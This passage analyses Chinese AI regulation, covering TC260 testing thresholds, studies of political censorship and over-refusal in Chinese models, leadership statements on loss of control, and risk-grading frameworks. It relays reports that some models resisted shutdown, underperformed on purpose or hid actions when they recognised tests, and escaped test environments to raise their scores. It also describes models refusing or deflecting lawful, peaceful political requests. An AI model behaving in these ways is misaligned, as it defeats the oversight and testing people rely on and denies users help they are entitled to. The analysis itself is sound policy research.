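These calculations assume that the company tests once, with questions that represent what users will ask. But neither document limits the number of attempts, and the rival at 88 percent would have about even odds of passing at least once in 25 independent samples. In practice, it could pass more easily because the 2025 standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, and does not bar those questions from the final test. A high score may therefore show only that the model has learned the company's own questions.

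Even an honest pass allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. All of them count equally, whether they insult somebody's occupation or incite terrorism. A model could also fail on an entire subject. If its bank has 2,000 questions, with only the minimum of 140 on other people's rights, it could get all 140 wrong and still score about 93 percent if it made no other mistakes. Similarly, in a bank of 500 questions that it should refuse, a model could answer all 20 on subversion and still refuse 96 percent. The pass marks alone would not reveal such a gap, though officials would presumably notice it when they tried the model themselves.

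Marking the answers also involves judgement. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tongji University in Shanghai, three legal experts independently judged a model's answers to 249 questions. Their agreement on compliance was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but a model scoring close to 90 percent could pass with one marker and fail with another.

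### What changed in 2025

As a recommended national standard, the document ranks higher than it did as a committee's technical document, but most of its numbers now have less formal status. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels both appendices 资料性 ("informative"). One contains the list of 31 risks and the other contains the testing methods. Only the 5 percent limit for data sources and the 90 percent rule for answers appear in the main text. In TC260-003, the list of risks and the pass marks for training data and refusals were all formal parts of the requirements.

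This probably makes little difference to a company that wants a filing number, since the standard's introduction links it directly to filing and registration. The earlier document was also flexible, despite its specific numbers. It only recommended a size for the question banks, so a company could fall short and still report full conformity. A company that missed a firm requirement could explain why or describe how it planned to comply later.

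The 2025 standard gives detailed instructions for checking each requirement, including which records an assessor should inspect. It extends the tests to every type of content and every language that a service supports. Companies must also check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For models that run on a phone or other device, the company must install a security module that screens output and keeps logs. The device receives new keywords and security fixes when it connects to the network.

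Several provisions of TC260-003 disappeared. It had required companies that built on another company's foundation model to choose one that had completed a filing. It had also required an assessment of whether chip and software supplies were secure, and the signatures of three responsible managers on a self-assessment. Companies had to consider suspending a user who entered unlawful content three times in a row or five times in a day, but now they set and announce their own limits. Losing the foundation-model clause may matter least, since application registration already depends on a filed model.

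### How Chinese models handle political questions

A company loses its chance of a filing number if its model says something forbidden. It risks less if the model is too cautious, because the company itself chooses the questions that the model must answer. This should lead companies to err on the side of refusal, and most research on Chinese models finds that it does.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, ERNIE Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between zero and 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, up to about 22 percent for DeepSeek. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo,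 the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were probably not just worse at answering. But this study cannot show the effect of the numerical test, because Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023 and tested three of the four Chinese models that year, before TC260-003 existed. ChatGLM, tested in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. This is consistent with an effect of regulation, but the model's academic origins could also explain it.

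*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, isolates the effect of a request's subject more cleanly. It took 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 percent of the English requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in the invented place. Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not do the same for a Chinese one.

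American models showed the same pattern, with refusal rates of 22.9 percent for China and zero for the foreign democracy. Chinese regulation therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though the pattern was much weaker in American models.

Liu and colleagues also found that, across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that only criticised a government and 66 percent of requests to organise people against one. The models also refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government. Older Chinese internet censorship similarly concentrated on collective action, but the models block more ordinary criticism than that pattern would predict. Three of the four models could distinguish criticism from organisation when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so an inability to distinguish the two does not explain the excess refusals.

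The 2025 standard requires models to answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain unlawful content. Refusing to help with a peaceful, pro-government petition seems to break that rule. But the 5 percent limit on refusals applies only to questions from the company's own question bank, and a company has little reason to include questions about petitions.

Refusal rates also miss censorship that takes the form of an evasive answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the difference in outright refusals between requests set in China and abroad fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more often, for instance by directing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of the answers in Chinese and 2 percent of those in English.

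*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for omissions by comparing DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that had appeared in articles censored in China. The model returned an error or a blank for only 12 topics (1.9 percent). For another 72 (about 11 percent), its reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the keywords. Neither problem occurred with 20 control topics. The keyword method is crude, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words, but it catches answers that change the subject.

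This result looks far milder than the 36 percent refusal rate that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, probably largely because Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as refusals, while Pan and Xu also counted apologies. The questions also differed. A model's "censorship rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows the questions and the scoring rule.

None of these studies shows how the restrictions got into the models. Companies may train them to refuse, or the training data may already reflect censorship and propaganda. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 64,000 additional examples based on state-scripted text. The model called China an autocracy before this training and democratic afterwards. Missing knowledge can also look like censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies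 refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but cautioned that some refusals came from models that did not recognise the person.

Foreign models' results help show how demanding the official test is. Cui and colleagues gave 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese and judged the answers by TC260-003. Most of the questions came from a set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the official documents. Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 95.7, against 98.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.2, and Yi-34B, an older Chinese model, scored 73.2.

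Foreign models trailed Chinese ones most on core socialist values and on questions about China's constitution, but did about as well on commercial violations. A model with ordinary foreign safety training can therefore pass on average and still be weakest on the subjects that matter most to the CAC. The refusal test and the officials' own questions probably do more than the 90 percent rule to keep such a model out.

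The wording of the questions also matters. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges the Judges?* that four Chinese models gave unsafe answers to at most 3.35 percent of plainly worded risky questions, but to between 11.68 and 30.05 percent of disguised ones.

### Dangers outside the test

TC260 did consider more extreme dangers in 2024. In chapter 4 of TC260-003, it told companies to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to pay attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

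The committee attached no questions or pass marks to this instruction. The security assessment had to cover only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could report full conformity without examining any of these dangers. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

Some dangerous answers would still count as failures. If Lychee helped a user make a chemical weapon, a marker could classify the answer under national security, terrorism or content that other laws prohibit. But the company does not have to include a question about weapons, and one bad answer would lower Lychee's score by a tenth of a percentage point.

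Deception and self-replication are harder to assess by testing individual answers. The entry for "false and harmful information" concerns what an answer contains, so it would not expose a model that behaved well because it had recognised the test. The new check for backdoors comes closest to a test for hidden behaviour, but assessors only review the company's methods and records, and there is no pass mark. To find out whether a model can copy itself, a tester would have to give it access to computers and watch what it does, which is part of the separate field of dangerous-capability testing.

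The requirements also do not increase with a model's abilities. A company with a small customer-service bot and a laboratory with a frontier model both need 2,000 test questions and can pass with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000.

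## 2023–2026: Catastrophic risk and loss of control enter national policy

While TC260 was setting pass marks for chatbots, China's leaders began to endorse statements about much larger dangers. They did so twice within two weeks in the autumn of 2023, both times in front of foreign governments. Similar wording then appeared in a Party decision, a State Council plan, a statute and, in July 2026, a speech in which Xi Jinping warned of loss of control over AI.

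These texts are the best public evidence of what the leadership fears, but none of them gives an official the power to stop a model.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Wording on security and control | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | "Equal emphasis on development and security"; AI "always remains under human control" | Nobody; a proposal to other countries |
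| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China and the US, and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nobody; a political declaration |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | The Party's Central Committee | "Oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Party and state officials, by 2029 |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Xi Jinping | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Officials, with no deadline |
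| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The Chinese government | Safety and controllability as one principle among several | Nobody; a proposal to other countries |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | The State Council | Technology monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response | Ministries and local governments |
| January 2026 (in force) | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | The legislature's Standing Committee | "Risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" | The state, with no detailed duties for companies |
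| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | The National People's Congress | Growth through AI, with better laws and ethical rules | Ministries and local governments |

### Statements for foreign readers

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a summit for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese-backed infrastructure. The Initiative made the formula in Article 3 of the Interim Measures part of China's foreign policy. It also proposed that governments test AI systems according to their level of risk, and made laboratories responsible for keeping AI under human control.

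The US government tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China a day before China announced the Initiative. The Initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a phrase plainly aimed at Washington. Chinese diplomats have paired safety with complaints about American restrictions ever since.

Two weeks later a Chinese vice minister of science attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and China signed its declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. They were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted. They promised to study these risks together and to develop their own policies,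 but the declaration did not require anyone to test a model or delay its release.

That is still some of the most explicit language about catastrophe that the Chinese government has endorsed. However, British officials drafted it, and the main Party and State Council texts of the next two years did not repeat the word "catastrophic".

### The wording moves into domestic plans

The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024, produced a long list of reforms for officials to complete by 2029. The Committee named AI among strategic industries that deserve support and, in a passage on managing online opinion, called for better ways to develop and manage generative AI. In the chapter on national security, it told officials to set up a system of AI safety oversight. The same paragraph also covers food and drugs, workplace accidents, natural disasters and biosecurity.

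In the same document, the Party's leaders assigned AI both to the propaganda system and to the people who deal with explosions and epidemics. They did not explain what the new oversight system should examine.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi spent much of it on self-reliance in chips and software, but he also said that AI brought risks the country had never faced and should be "safe, reliable and controllable". He told officials to speed up lawmaking and to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

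The State Council had already used that last phrase in the 2017 plan, and Xi had used it at an earlier study session in 2018, so it is weaker evidence of new concern than it looks. The early warning and emergency response measures were newer. They suit sudden events, such as a large cyberattack, better than unwelcome content, which a censor can filter one answer at a time.

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan is mainly a programme for spreading the technology, and safety governance is the tenth of its 13 points. Geopolitechs (2025) summarised Li's speech as three suggestions: wider access to AI, then joint innovation, and finally governance.

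The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions followed a month later. They called for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 70 percent of the economy and society by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. As in 2017, the State Council set numerical targets but none for security. The dangers it named were fairly ordinary, including opaque models, invented facts and algorithmic discrimination. But it also repeated Xi's instruction on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which turned a remark to the Politburo into a task for ministries.

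The new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law shows the same order of priorities. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, risk appears in the middle of a sentence about growth. The state first supports research and builds up data and computing power, then improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision", and finally promotes AI's use and "sound development".

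Cowhig's main text is a September 2026 article by the law professor Zou Xuegeng in *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper. Zou argues that the legislature treated AI neither as a danger to contain nor as an industry exempt from rules. His examples of danger are face-swapping and voice cloning by fraudsters, and he discusses a document on such disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued that month. The article gives little reason to connect the clause with catastrophe.

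The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) also puts growth first. In its recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee urged the country to seize the "commanding heights" of industrial AI, then called for better laws, policies and ethical principles in the next sentence. It placed AI alongside biology, nuclear technology and space in its passage on national security. The Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) highlights the final plan's strategy of developing models, chips, cloud computing and applications together.

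Xi said in July 2026 that China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan set that figure as the 2030 target for the core AI industry, so growth appears to be ahead of schedule, though the two categories may not be the same.

### Mythos turns an abstract risk into a practical one

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Selected organisations received it first so they could fix their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published that June by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. Also in June, Anthropic opened a model of this class to the public, with safeguards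 that sent some requests to a weaker model.

A leading developer had held back a model because of an ability that TC260's tests do not measure, which raised an awkward question for Chinese officials.

Two Chinese scientists helped to draft a response within weeks. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former dean at Tsinghua University, met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published their joint statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some cyberattack abilities within a year that only states had possessed, and they thought some damage was already likely.

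The signatories' main proposal was that governments and developers agree on thresholds for models' hacking ability. A model that crossed one would need testing before deployment, and its developer might have to delay the launch. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the parameters after publication.

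On biology, they reported that in two years leading models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on tasks such as planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. They suggested graded oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, with the authorities getting early access to the riskiest systems. They also suggested that developers of open-weight models look for ways to remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data.

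The statement mentions loss of control near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The scientists treated hacking as the present danger and biological weapons as the next one. Their statement does not commit any government, and the Chinese state did not adopt it. But it shows that respected figures in Beijing were willing to argue publicly for holding back dangerous models, including open ones.

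Mythos probably affected the diplomacy more than the domestic wording, since Xi had asked for early warning systems a year before the model appeared. Chinese and American officials could discuss the danger it posed without first agreeing about values or censorship, because criminals and terrorists could use such a model against either country. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, analysts quoted by Malay Mail (2026) listed cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and AI-designed bioweapons among the fears behind the talks.

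### Xi's four questions

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (2026), he asked the audience four questions. The first was "How to get along with thinking machines?" The others were how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance could keep up with ethical problems, and how everyone could benefit from AI while the gap between countries widened.

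He put growth first in his answers, calling for open source, cooperation and the use of AI throughout industry. Security came second, ahead of cultural diversity and global governance. He said governments should take both "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ensure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he added that they must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

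The language on human control came from the 2023 Initiative, and the emergency mechanisms came from the 2025 study session. In 2023, however, laboratories were responsible for maintaining control. Xi now tied that responsibility to laws and state systems, which would give regulators a larger role.

Xi's mention of loss of control was his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference. He had given a similar warning in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Outsiders see only summaries of such sessions, whereas this was a public speech to a Chinese and foreign audience.

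What he meant is less certain. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks the phrase "inherent risks" may reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Under that definition, a society could lose control by slowly handing its decisions to machines, even if the machines worked properly.

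Speakers at the conference discussed control in more practical terms. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, another contributor to the forum, heard them ask whether AI agents should carry legal liability and whether humanoid robots should have identity numbers from manufacture to disposal so that officials could monitor them. Legal liability and identity numbers are familiar tools of Chinese administration. They would help to trace a misbehaving robot, but it is hard to see how they would help with a model that copied itself onto a foreign server.

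### An international organisation in Shanghai

The day before Xi spoke, governments signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed for China. According to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest of Chinese technology news, the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote international cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. The digest mentions no power to inspect laboratories or restrict models.

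The organisation has 38 founding members, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a translation of a front-page article in *People's Daily*. China's planning commission and other departments issued a cooperation plan at the same conference. Safety governance is seventh of the plan's eight actions, after data, computing power, open source, applications, training and standards. Xi mostly offered developing countries practical help, such as 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

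The organisation seems designed mainly to spread Chinese technology and give poorer countries a say in the rules, though its members may care about safety too, particularly if they use Chinese models in hospitals or power grids. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it in DigiChina's forum as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance. She thinks China is making a better offer than it did in most of its earlier attempts to found such bodies, which had little success. But she wants to see a wider range of members before she calls this one a success.

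### Talks with Washington

Chinese and American officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks under Trump began only after the Beijing summit of May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and spoke in general terms about progress and common welfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, speaking of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

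Expectations for the next round were low. A person quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) thought officials might at least agree on what counts as a frontier model. The two sides met in New York on 20 September, with both AI and trade on the agenda. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy, led the Chinese team. The official report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in only one sentence, at the end.

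Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced a firmer result. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight points of agreement. The seventh sets up an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", schedules its next session for November and provides for a communication channel for AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Xinhua's list uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

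On 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in which he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report of his speech. That would bring the dialogue close to the London scientists' proposal, though exchanging methods is much easier than agreeing on a threshold. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

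When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed global rules that might stifle AI. China's account of the meeting describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent reported a further understanding that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but Bessent's remarks are thin evidence for such a broad commitment.

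The dialogue has not yet changed anything for a company waiting to release a model. It could do so indirectly if the two governments agreed on what a dangerous model is and how to test for one, because Chinese regulators would then have a definition that their own content tests lack.

### Three explanations of Beijing's motives

Specialists disagree about why this language has spread. Some attribute it to growing concern about catastrophe. Others suspect that "security" still mainly means political stability, or that talk of safety helps China gain diplomatic support and compete with the United States. These motives can coexist, but each would lead officials to use the language in different settings and act on it differently.

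The diplomatic explanation fits the earliest texts best. China accepted the word "catastrophic" in a non-binding foreign declaration. In his 2026 speech, Xi asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's phrase for American chip controls. In a report from Fudan, Yao criticises Western governments for giving safety less attention and notes that Britain and the United States have renamed their AI safety institutes. While Western governments give safety less attention, China can present itself as the responsible power without giving up much.

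Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a more sympathetic version of this argument in DigiChina's forum. Lu argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the best in the world, in Lu's view, China cannot lead internationally without addressing other countries' fears. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

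Diplomacy explains the domestic texts less well. Xi called for monitoring and emergency response at a Politburo session, and the State Council repeated the request to its ministries, almost a year before he presented the same list to foreign guests. In July 2026 TC260 was recruiting organisations to draft guidance on emergency management for AI applications, a document few foreign governments will read. At least some policymakers in Beijing evidently expect AI emergencies and want officials to prepare for them.

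The stability explanation has some force when it comes to the sort of emergency the state has in mind. In 2018 the CAC used "losing control" to mean losing control of crowds, and the tests for a filing are still mostly political and social. When *People's Daily* explained in August 2026 how China balances development and security, it quoted a Tsinghua dean on "content security and data security".

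The leadership has kept the political meaning of security but added physical dangers to it. A purely political meaning would not explain why the Central Committee put AI oversight in a paragraph with epidemics and industrial accidents when it already had a separate passage on generative AI and public opinion. The same *People's Daily* article also praised a safety evaluation that asked 38 models 313 high-risk science and technology questions.

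The best test of how seriously officials take those dangers is what they allow when caution has drawbacks. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to coincide with the conference at which Xi warned of loss of control. It then published the weights for anyone to download. *People's Daily* celebrated this as a national achievement. It also quoted with approval a *New York Times* comparison in which America treats frontier models like nuclear weapons, while China treats them like nuclear energy, a lower-risk technology to share and sell.

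The London scientists had used nuclear energy to make the opposite point. They argued that AI should be tested, and delayed where necessary, because Chernobyl had destroyed public trust in reactors for decades. A government that shared their estimate of the danger would be most cautious about open-weight releases.

Schaefer plausibly attributes the choice to the popularity of Chinese open models abroad. With few cheap American alternatives, Beijing has a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. She nevertheless expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati cautions against reading such rules as proof that Beijing has changed its mind. Media reports in July suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, but it could do so only to keep know-how from leaking to competitors.

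Concern about severe AI accidents and misuse therefore seems real, and it has grown since 2024. There is much less evidence that the leadership shares many AI safety researchers' fear that a highly capable system might permanently escape human control. If Beijing withheld a commercially valuable model from both Chinese and foreign users because it had failed a test for dangerous abilities, that would be stronger evidence than a restriction that protected Chinese know-how, which would not settle the question.

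## 2024–2026: How Chinese frameworks grade risk

Two months after Xi Jinping asked his four questions in Shanghai, TC260 published *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), the third AI Safety Governance Framework in three years. In the preface, TC260 promises to look for the "correct answers". The committee released the framework on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in the eastern city of Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

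TC260's frameworks are much more detailed than the leadership's statements about human control. They list the risks of AI and suggest how companies and officials should address them. Since 2025 they have also included a method for ranking those risks. A regulator could use a ranking to decide which systems need closer review before release. The content tests cannot help with that decision because they apply the same way to every model.

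The framework's drafters work closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's own data and technology support centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the bodies that wrote version 3.0 under CAC guidance.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
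| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Three dimensions and five levels | The same three dimensions, with measures to match the grade |
| Advice arranged by | Type of reader, such as developer or user | Stage in the life of a system | Stage in the life of a system |
| New emphasis | Flaws in models and their misuse | Open-source models, effects on society, catastrophic risks | Agents, robots, autonomous cyberattacks, self-improvement |

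### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from. *Inherent* risks are weaknesses in AI models, algorithms, data, chips and software. *Application* risks arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously, or use it where its errors do harm. *Derivative* risks are AI's wider effects on society, culture, ethics and the environment.

A model that reads X-rays can pose all three kinds of risk. Labelling mistakes in its training scans create an inherent risk. If a clinic uses the model to look for a disease it wasn't trained to recognise, that is an application risk. If hospitals stop training radiologists because the model is cheaper, that is a derivative risk, even if the model works perfectly.

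Version 1.0 had only the first two classes. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European standards office in China, version 2.0 added the third a year later to cover job losses, the demand for energy and resources, and threats to education and innovation. TC260 also reorganized its advice to follow a system from design to use. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes this change as a move away from a "static list of risks".

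The three classes group risks without ranking them, and loss of control appears in all three. In version 3.0, a model that breaks rules to finish a task is an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own is an application risk, and AI that escapes human control is a derivative risk. The classes may help decide who should act, since a developer can retrain a model but can do little about unemployment. They help less with a model that deceives its testers, because the developer, the company that deploys it and the state would all have reason to act.

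The list also shows how broad *anquan* remains. TC260's inherent risks include flaws in chips and software, but also countries using export controls to cut off the supply of AI technology. It does not name the United States. A Chinese security official would think of this risk, though an engineer looking for ways a model might fail probably would not.

### Agents, robots and self-improvement

TC260's reason for a third version is that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent, a model that can plan and use other software, may book a trip or change a company's records without a person approving each step. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, sees this as a structural change. In an interview with state television, reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen says the internet used to copy human behaviour into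 virtual space, whereas agents can carry actions from virtual space into the physical world.

Version 3.0 has a separate framework for managing the risks of agents, which fills nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading principles. In the main list, TC260 divides the dangers into four groups. Suppose, for example, that a power company lets an agent balance the electricity supply in part of a city.

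- **Identity and permissions.** The agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker steals its credentials and sends commands in its name.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands its goal. Told to prevent an overload, it cuts off a district that contains a hospital.
- **Tools.** The agent relies on a weather service to predict demand, and somebody tampers with the forecasts.
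- **Memory.** A false record from last month, which the agent has stored as fact, leads it to a bad decision today.

Only the second group mainly concerns the model's reasoning ability. The other three resemble ordinary computer security problems. Standard remedies such as narrow permissions and checks on incoming data would help with them, but a model with a stolen password would still be dangerous even if it reasoned better.

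TC260 lists separate risks for robots and other "embodied" AI. Their sensors can misread the world, their movements can injure people, and their human-like design can encourage emotional dependence. TC260 also warns that in groups of machines, such as warehouse robots or connected cars, a fault in one may spread to the rest.

TC260 warns that AI lets unskilled people carry out cyberattacks by giving orders in plain language, and that defences relying on fixed rules cannot keep up. It also describes a less familiar risk, that an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack by itself and break into other systems, in severe cases causing large-scale incidents without warning.

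TC260 supports this with industry reports of actual behaviour. According to these reports, some models have resisted attempts to shut them down, and some have performed worse on purpose or hidden what they did once they recognised a test. Others broke out of a test environment and entered outside systems to improve their scores. The committee does not claim to have reproduced these cases, but it concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust the results of safety tests.

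That conclusion matters for the CAC's filing procedure, in which officials use test accounts to decide whether a chatbot may open to the public. They have to assume that a model behaves the same way with them as with everyone else. This is probably safe enough for political questions, since a company trains its model to give everyone the same answer. It would be a poor assumption about a more capable system that could distinguish official tests from ordinary use.

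TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already warned that AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and escape human control. But it treated this as speculation about the future and placed it among ethical problems. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0, along with the fear that models could spread knowledge about weapons. By version 3.0, TC260 could point to incidents.

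According to the preface to Version 3.0, AI also already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn to optimise themselves. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of this process could exceed what people can predict and control, but says only that the matter needs "attention and vigilance".

The committee is a little more definite about AI's catastrophic risks, and calls for work on shared rules to deal with them. The word "catastrophic" had not appeared in the main Party and State Council texts since China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The same passage repeats the formula about equal emphasis on development and security. It then makes innovation the "first priority" of governance and preventing risk its starting point and goal, which is broad enough that a ministry could cite it to support almost any decision.

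### From low to extremely serious

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed that the state register AI systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold, but it did not specify the threshold. China's export controls later included thresholds for frontier models, while the committee's own grading scheme focused on how people use a system.

The scheme grades risk on three dimensions. The *use scenario* is the setting in which the AI works, such as a classroom or a hospital. The *level of intelligence* covers what the system can do and how independently it does it. The *scale of use* covers how widely people rely on it. Version 2.0 introduced these dimensions and five levels of risk, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the dimensions and again has an appendix on grading.

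In Chinese, the top four levels have the same names as the government's grades for disasters and accidents. Under the State Council's 2007 rules, a workplace accident is extremely serious if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100 or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan. Officials can apply these limits because they count the harm after an accident, but someone who grades an AI system before its release has to predict harm that may never occur.

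TC260 has begun to turn the scheme into a national standard. On 15 July 2026 it published a draft on classifying and grading the security of AI applications, which China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, has summarised. A developer or operator would first classify an application by its setting, its task (such as writing text, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously) and its capabilities. It would then estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and assign the application one of five levels.

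The draft differs slightly from the framework, though the same committee wrote both. The framework's dimensions are setting, intelligence and scale of use. The draft uses the task instead of scale to classify an application, and scale presumably enters later, as part of severity. This seems an improvement, because whether a system recommends an action or carries it out may matter more than how many people use it, and a company that had to consider only the framework's three dimensions might overlook that difference.

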